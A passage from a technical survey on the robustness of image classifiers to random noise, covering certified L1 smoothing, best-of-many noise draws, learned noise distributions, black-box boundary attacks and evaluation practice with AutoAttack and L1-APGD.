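At large radii, uniform noise leaves most noisy values with no information about the original image. To certify a radius of 4, γ must be greater than 4, so the standard deviation must be more than 2.3 times the whole range from black to white. If γ = 6, any noisy value between −5 and 6 could have come from any original brightness with equal probability, and about 92% of values fall in that range. The network has to learn to ignore them and use the few outside it.

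Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L_1 Certified Robustness*, solve this problem without adding noise. For each pixel, their method draws a random splitting point between 0 and 2γ, then replaces the pixel with the midpoint of the section of the brightness range (0 to 1) that contains it. With a split at 0.4, a pixel of 0.3 becomes 0.2 and a pixel of 0.9 becomes 0.7. If the splitting point is above 1, the pixel becomes 0.5 whatever its original value, so the network has only one value to ignore.

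An attacker's change to a pixel makes a difference only if the split falls between the old and new values, which happens with probability |δᵢ|/2γ. Adding these probabilities over all pixels gives at most ‖δ‖₁/2γ, the same bound as for uniform noise. This bound holds even if the splits depend on one another, so a single random number can determine all of them. Since pixels have only 256 brightness levels, that number has a limited set of useful values, and the program can compute p exactly by trying them all. With noise equivalent to a standard deviation of 3.5, this takes about 3,100 runs of the network and 0.41 seconds per image, compared with 100,000 runs and 13.44 seconds for uniform noise.

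On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certify 72% of images at an L1 radius of 0.5, 51% at 2 and 36% at 4. Their reproduction of uniform noise with stability training certifies 71%, 47% and 27% at the same radii.

### The 2026 "Laplace-Bridged" results

Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) report much higher figures in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*. For CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 3, they list 76.1% with Laplacian noise and 81.0% with uniform noise, without training the network on noise. The "Laplace" in the title refers to an approximation, not the noise. Their method runs the network once on the clean image, uses its gradients to predict how noise would change the outputs, and converts that prediction into a simpler distribution over class probabilities. It then estimates p by sampling from this distribution instead of sampling noisy images.

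These figures can't be compared with the others because their validity depends on the approximation. When Lin and colleagues applied ordinary sampling to networks trained without noise, it certified only 7% to 13% of CIFAR-10 images at L1 radii from 0.5 to 3. In their L2 test with Gaussian noise of σ = 0.5, the vote over real noisy copies was right on 8.4% of images even at radius zero, while the approximate method gave 85.4%. Sampling error can't explain such a gap with 100,000 draws, so the approximate p must be far from the real one.

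Their confidence bound accounts only for sampling error under the approximate distribution, not for the error of the approximation. The prediction from gradients is accurate for small noise, but noise with σ = 0.5 has an L2 norm of about 28 on a CIFAR-10 image. The method also builds a new approximation around each image, whereas the proof of the certified radius assumes one fixed base classifier. Levine and Feizi's results are therefore a better guide to what L1 certificates can guarantee.

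Lin and colleagues' results are still useful for comparing the noises. With noise training and ordinary sampling, Laplacian noise certifies 33.2% of CIFAR-10 images at an L1 radius of 1 using PixelDP's inequalities, and 38.8% using the better formula. Uniform noise certifies 59.4% under the same conditions. Switching to uniform noise therefore raised the share of certified images much more than improving the proof for Laplacian noise did.

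### What a certificate covers

The guarantee applies only to the vote. *Position* (2025) describes the model as "re-construed" as a smoothed classifier, and only this new classifier gets the certificate. The base classifier may still make errors right next to the image. It may even misclassify the clean image itself, since a single point has no effect on p. Running the base classifier once without noise therefore carries no guarantee. One run with noise isn't enough either, because near the edge of the certified radius the base classifier might be right only slightly more than half the time.

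The certified radii are also small compared with the budgets in most attack tests. An L1 radius of 4 allows an attacker to change four colour values from 0 to 1, or all 3,072 values by a third of a grey level. The usual L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows an L1 change of up to 96. Yang and colleagues prove that the radii are small partly because of the method itself. If a certificate uses only p, the L1 and L2 radii at which it can guarantee useful accuracy don't grow with the size of the image, and the L-infinity radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

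Finally, the noise must have exactly the distribution that the proof assumes. Clipping the noisy image is fine, because it can be treated as the first step of the base classifier, but clamping the noise values invalidates the guarantee. Clamping sets many noise values exactly to the limit, and even a tiny change to a pixel shifts the resulting pixel values to ones that previously had zero probability. By changing many pixels imperceptibly, an attacker could almost eliminate the overlap between the noisy images made from the original and those made from the altered image. High scores under clamped noise, such as those that PRBench probably measures, therefore can't be converted into certified radii with the Gaussian or Laplacian formula.

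## From fixed noise to searched-for noise and worst-case attacks

An adversary would search for a perturbation that fools the classifier rather than use a random one. A tester can move gradually from noise towards such a search, starting with just repeated random draws.

### The best of many draws

Foolbox has versions of its Gaussian and uniform noise attacks that draw noise repeatedly, 100 times by default, and count the attack as successful if any draw causes an error. If one draw fools the classifier with probability p, the best of n independent draws does so with probability

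$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

With p = 1% and n = 100, this is 63%. Rare errors therefore have a large effect on the score, and these are the errors for which the shape of the noise matters most. For an input three standard deviations from the boundary of a linear classifier, the success rates are:

| Noise | Weights | One draw | Best of 100 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | any | 0.135% | 12.6% |
| Laplacian | 100 equal | 0.145% | 13.5% |
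| Laplacian | 10 equal | 0.226% | 20.2% |
| Laplacian | 1 | 0.718% | 51.4% |

The difference between Laplacian and Gaussian noise grows from 0.6 to 39 percentage points for a classifier that relies on one input value, but stays below one point for a classifier that weights a hundred input values equally.

Drawing random noise repeatedly is a slow way to find noise that fools a classifier. With 100 draws of Gaussian noise, there is an even chance that at least one fools a linear classifier whose boundary is 2.5 standard deviations away. With 10,000 draws, the boundary can be only 3.8 standard deviations away for the same chance. Laplacian noise reaches 6.3 with 10,000 draws if the classifier has a single weight, but does no better than Gaussian noise if it has thousands of weights of similar size. On a CIFAR-10 image, an attacker who could aim a noise vector of the same length straight at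 the boundary would reach it from 55 standard deviations away.

*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) includes Foolbox's Gaussian noise among its L2 attacks. It runs this attack with ten restarts, and recommends restarts because they noticeably raise the success of attacks that don't use gradients. Its random attack for L1 is salt-and-pepper noise, not Laplacian noise.

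### Learning the noise distribution

Wang and colleagues search for a harmful distribution instead of a harmful draw. Their measure, non-parametric probabilistic robustness, is the lowest probability of a correct label under any distribution ω in an admissible set P:

$$\inf_{\omega\in P}\ \mathbb{E}_{\delta\sim\omega}\big[\mathbf 1\{f(x+\delta)=y\}\big].$$

Here y is the true label, and every distribution in P must stay within the budget. They prove that, averaged over inputs,

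$$\text{worst-case robustness}\ \le\ \text{robustness to learned noise}\ \le\ \text{robustness to fixed noise}.$$

The right-hand inequality holds because the fixed noise is one of the distributions in P, and the minimum can't exceed any member's score. The left-hand inequality holds because a distribution can cause errors only if the budget contains a perturbation that causes one. It becomes an equality if P includes point masses, which put all their probability on a single perturbation, because the worst noise in P is then the worst-case perturbation.

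Excluding point masses doesn't necessarily restore the gap. Wang and colleagues prove a strict inequality for continuous distributions when the harmful perturbations fill no volume. In a real network they usually fill some volume, so a narrow enough noise distribution could lie entirely within the harmful region and score as low as a worst-case attack. Any gap in practice comes from limits on P or on the search.

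The estimator limits P to mixtures of 3, 7 or 12 Gaussians. A small network takes features of the image, the true label, both or neither as input, and outputs the weight, mean and covariance of each component. The program picks a component at random, draws a vector of 128 or 256 numbers from it, and smoothly interpolates the vector to the size of the image. It then applies γ·tanh to each value to keep it between −γ and γ.

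Training adjusts the small network, but not the classifier, to reduce the margin between the classifier's score for the true label and its highest score for any other label. A random choice between components has no gradient, so training uses a weighted blend of them, with the weight gradually concentrating on one component. After 50 passes through the training data, the program samples noise from the learned distribution for the test images and counts how many the classifier labels correctly, leaving out images it misclassified without noise.

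The learned noise has seven components and depends on both the image and the label. The scores below are percentages at an L-infinity budget of 16/255, twice the usual one.

| Dataset | Network | Learned | Gaussian | Laplacian | Uniform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 76.3 | 95.3 | 95.1 | 97.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-50 | 86.8 | 92.4 | 92.2 | 94.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG-16 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 88.8 | 93.4 |
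| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-50 | 81.3 | 94.2 | 94.0 | 96.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 58.7 | 86.5 | 86.2 | 91.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50 | 58.9 | 80.7 | 80.3 | 86.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | VGG-16 | 52.1 | 75.9 | 75.4 | 83.5 |
| CIFAR-100 | WideResNet-50 | 58.9 | 82.9 | 82.6 | 88.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-18 | 53.2 | 92.3 | 92.1 | 95.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | ResNet-50 | 64.5 | 92.1 | 91.9 | 95.2 |
| Tiny ImageNet | VGG-16 | 59.0 | 93.1 | 92.9 | 95.7 |
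| Tiny ImageNet | WideResNet-50 | 59.9 | 93.6 | 93.4 | 96.2 |

The four networks score lower under Laplacian noise than under Gaussian noise in every row, but by less than half a point, and they rank in the same order under both on all three datasets. The pattern resembles PRBench's, so these noises were probably clamped in the same way. Learned noise lowers scores by 5 to 39 points more than Laplacian noise does, but AutoAttack leaves at most 0.02% of the labels correct. Learned noise is therefore much closer to ordinary noise than to the worst case on most of these networks.

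### Does learned noise still represent noise?

Some of the fall in accuracy may occur because the learned noise is larger. The comparison fixes the maximum change to each value, γ, but not the standard deviation. Noise that changes every value by the maximum has a root mean square change of γ, compared with 0.58γ for uniform noise and about 0.72γ for clamped Gaussian or Laplacian noise. By this measure, the learned noise can be up to 73% larger than uniform noise.

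In the main results, the learned distribution also depends on the true label, which no sensor has. Its mean doesn't have to be zero, so it may consist of one harmful pattern with some scatter around it. In one version that depended on neither the image nor the label, a single component had 99.98% of the weight.

That version is the easiest to defend as noise, because a dirty lens or a faulty sensor could put the same pattern on every picture. With seven components, it scores 73.3% on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18. But the earlier results suggest that if P contained only independent, zero-mean noise of a fixed standard deviation, the lowest score would be close to the Gaussian score for most image classifiers. A tester who wants the measure to describe a sensor would have to put such physical limits into P.

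The score may also not be a minimum, because the search evidently didn't find the minimum in every case. Independent noise is a special case of image-dependent noise, so the most harmful image-dependent distribution should be at least as harmful as the most harmful independent one. Wang and colleagues prove this, yet the same network scores 84.2% under their image-dependent noise, 11 points higher than under the independent noise. It scores 64.9% under noise that depends only on the label. These figures don't match their conclusion that more dependence consistently gives lower scores.

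The score depends heavily on the search. The label-dependent score falls to 36.9% when the program skips the enlargement step and learns the noise at full image size. Wang and colleagues left this version out of the main experiments because training was unstable and took a lot of computation. In a test on a small part of CIFAR-10, the score for a three-component mixture fell from 39% after 100 passes to 25% after 500.

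Even the ranking of networks is uncertain. The CIFAR-10 ResNet-50 leads the ResNet-18 by 10.5 points under learned noise, though it trails under all three fixed noises. For the learned-noise scores, the estimator used features from the network under test. When it used ResNet-18 features for both networks, the lead shrank to 3.9 points.

Wang and colleagues want to measure a classifier's minimum robustness when the noise distribution is unknown, and don't intend the measure as an attack. An imperfect search can't establish this minimum, because a better search might find a lower score. It can show that a classifier is less robust than its scores under Gaussian or Laplacian noise suggest, which is useful when those scores are near 100%. For example, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 scores 99.8% under both fixed noises and 95.6% under learned noise.

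Learned noise saves less computation once fitting time is included. Evaluating the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 takes 4 seconds with learned noise and 30 with AutoAttack, but fitting the noise distribution first takes 50 passes of about 69 seconds each, or nearly an hour.

### Heavy-tailed steps in a black-box search

An attack can also use random draws to search for a single perturbation. The Boundary Attack, which needs only the classifier's labels, starts from a random image that the classifier gets wrong and moves towards the original. At each step it draws a random direction, moves a little sideways and then a little closer, and keeps the step only if the label is still wrong.

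The original attack draws Gaussian steps. *Black-Box Decision based Adversarial Attack with Symmetric α-stable Distribution*, by Srinivasan, Kuruoglu and colleagues, replaces them with draws from the symmetric α-stable family, which includes the Gaussian distribution at α = 2 and the much heavier-tailed Cauchy distribution at α = 1. The attack rescales each draw to a set length, so heavy tails change only the step's direction, putting most of its length on a few pixels.

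They attacked 1,000 images from each dataset, with at most 5,000 steps per image. The average sizes of the final perturbations, converted to pixel values between 0 and 1, were:

| Dataset | Steps | L1 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian | 11.36 | 1.38 | 0.56 |
| MNIST | α = 1 | 8.89 | 1.29 | 0.57 |
| MNIST | α = 0.5 | 8.84 | 1.30 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | Gaussian | 3.51 | 0.093 | 0.0115 |
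| CIFAR-10 | α = 1 | 3.32 | 0.090 | 0.0116 |
| CIFAR-10 | α = 0.5 | 3.24 | 0.089 | 0.0115 |

At α = 0.5, the perturbation's L1 norm is 22% smaller than with Gaussian steps on MNIST and 8% smaller on CIFAR-10. Its L2 norm is 6% smaller on MNIST and 4% smaller on CIFAR-10. Nearly all the CIFAR-10 runs used their full 5,000 steps, so the CIFAR-10 results show which walk finds a smaller perturbation within that limit, not which would eventually find the smallest one.

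Srinivasan and colleagues conclude that decision boundaries have some structure aligned with the pixel axes. The gain may be larger on MNIST because the classifier there was adversarially trained against L-infinity changes of up to 0.3. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* found that such MNIST networks learn filters that act as thresholds. A threshold blocks many small changes but lets a few large ones through, which favours heavy-tailed steps.

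Laplacian noise isn't in this family, and its tails are much lighter than those of any member with α below 2. In high dimensions, its directions are only slightly more concentrated on single pixels than those of Gaussian noise, so Laplacian steps would probably bring a smaller gain.

### Evidence for a claim of L1 or L2 security

When evaluating a security claim, Carlini and colleagues use random noise to check the attack rather than to measure the defence. Random noise should succeed less often than a gradient-based attack, and if it doesn't, the gradient-based attack needs fixing. They suggest starting far from the image, shrinking the search after each success, and using a few hundred thousand draws on about a hundred images.

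Passing this check is weak evidence of robustness. At an L2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, 10,000 draws of Gaussian noise have an even chance of causing at least one misclassification only if a flat decision boundary lies within an L2 distance of 0.034 from the image. For Laplacian noise at an L1 budget of 12, the boundary must lie within an L2 distance of 0.021. Even in an undefended network, many images have no decision boundary that close.

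*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (2024) lists the missing noise test among several flaws in the evaluation of a defence called Sabre. Another flaw, and a clearer warning sign, was that the defence had higher accuracy against 100 steps of PGD than against a single-step attack, although more steps should make an attack stronger.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend testing with Gaussian noise of increasing strength when a defence is claimed to improve robustness in general, provided the defence wasn't trained on that noise. Noise-trained networks don't meet this condition, and testing them with Laplacian noise instead would hardly help, because robustness to one type of noise transfers well to the other.

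The main evidence for robustness has to come from attacks adapted to the defence. Carlini and colleagues recommend starting with the elastic-net attack for L1, the Carlini–Wagner attack for L2 and PGD for L-infinity. They count an image as robust only if it withstands every attack.

AutoAttack, introduced in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020), applies the same rule to four attacks: two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and Square Attack, a random search that needs no gradients. Some classifiers resist one of these attacks almost completely, but in the paper's tests at least one of the others always worked.

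*RobustBench* ranks classifiers against L2 and L-infinity attacks but not L1 attacks. It also excludes classifiers that make random choices, since standard attacks are unreliable against them. A defence that adds Laplacian or Gaussian noise at prediction time must therefore be tested with an attack designed for it.

The limited pixel range complicates L1 attacks. No value can change by more than 1, so an attacker can't use the whole of the usual L1 budget of 12 on the most influential value. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) shows that the best step pushes the most influential values to their limits one after another until the budget runs out. If brightness is evenly distributed, each value can change by about 0.5 on average in the useful direction, so a budget of 12 covers about 24 values.

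Earlier L1 attacks shrank a perturbation to fit the budget without accounting for the pixel range, then clipped the result, which left part of the budget unused. Croce and Hein's attack, L1-APGD, finds the nearest point that satisfies both limits. It starts by changing a fifth of all values and gradually narrows the selection. Croce and Hein combined it with L1 versions of AutoAttack's other parts and tested published CIFAR-10 defences on 1,000 images.

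The original evaluations had often been too optimistic. One defence's accuracy under attack fell from a reported 81.2% to 15.1% (Croce and Hein retrained it from its published code), another's from 59.6% to 7.6%, and a third's only from 53.0% to 46.5%. The new attack also improved adversarial training. A network trained with an older L1 attack had 7.9% accuracy under L1 attacks, while one trained with L1-APGD had 60.3%. Patil and colleagues measured an advantage for Laplacian noise under L1 attacks, which would be worth retesting with this method, averaged over the noise.

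A network that resists attacks under one norm may not resist them under another. In the same tests, a network trained against L-infinity attacks kept 4.9% accuracy under L1 attacks, and one trained against L2 attacks kept 26.9%. Training on several norms at once helps, but *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) found that networks trained on both L1 and L-infinity perturbations still had higher error rates than one could hope for.

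### Where the usual budgets come from

The conventional budgets on CIFAR-10 are 12 in L1, 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L-infinity. For MNIST, *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* uses 10, 2 and 0.3, respectively. RobustBench takes its budgets from earlier work and requires that no allowed change should alter the true label. Croce and Hein also took their L1 budget from earlier work. These budgets are conventions, and Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to justify the bound they choose.

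*Provable robustness against all adversarial l_p-perturbations for p≥1* (2019) also follows earlier work but gives a formula that links the three norms:

$$\varepsilon_2\approx\sqrt{\varepsilon_1\,\varepsilon_\infty}.$$

For a linear classifier, the L2 distance to the boundary is at least the square root of the L1 distance times the L-infinity distance. A linear classifier that withstands changes of 12 in L1 and 8/255 in L-infinity must therefore withstand 0.61 in L2, more than the usual 0.5. On MNIST the formula gives 1.73, slightly below the usual 2.

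Budgets chosen for worst-case attacks don't give equally strong noise. On a CIFAR-10 image they correspond to:

| Budget | Matching noise | Standard deviation, grey levels out of 255 | Typical L2 norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 in L1 | Laplacian | 1.4 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 in L2 | Gaussian | 2.3 | 0.50 |
| 8/255 in L-infinity | Uniform | 4.6 | 1.00 |

A tester who ran each noise at its conventional budget would find Laplacian noise the mildest, because it would be only about 60% as strong as Gaussian noise and 30% as strong as uniform noise. All three are also too weak to affect most networks much.

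### Noise tests as a measure of everyday risk

Defenders of noise tests accept that these tests don't measure security. Zhao argues that worst-case evaluation is often unnecessary for systems in benign environments, where it's enough to keep the risk of errors below an acceptable threshold. Engineers already specify safety-critical systems this way, for example by setting a limit on failures per hour or on the probability of failure each time the system has to act. Zhao adds that safety depends on the whole system, including its backups and human supervision, so a classifier's error rate is only one input to the safety calculation.

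The argument is persuasive where nobody has a reason to attack. Carlini and colleagues similarly write that if attacks are very unlikely and errors do little harm, a defence may not be worth any loss of accuracy on ordinary inputs.

But a claim about everyday risk needs the right noise distribution, especially when the acceptable risk is small. Consider a linear classifier with a hundred equal weights that fails on one in a million draws of Gaussian noise. Laplacian noise of the same standard deviation would cause about two thirds more errors. For an input three standard deviations from the boundary, the increase would be only about 7%. With 3,072 equal weights, the increase at a failure rate of one in a million would be about 2%.

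Measuring an error rate of one in a million to within about 10% takes about 100 million draws with plain sampling. Zhao describes a method that needs fewer draws, multi-level splitting, which breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones. If the noisy input moves closer to an error in six stages, each with a 10% chance given the one before, the error has a probability of one in a million, but the program has to estimate only the six larger probabilities.

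Repeated draws also occur without an adversary. A camera filming an unchanging scene at 30 frames per second takes 100 frames in just over three seconds, each with new sensor noise. If that noise is independent between frames and causes an error 1% of the time, the classifier has a 63% chance of making at least one error in those 100 frames.
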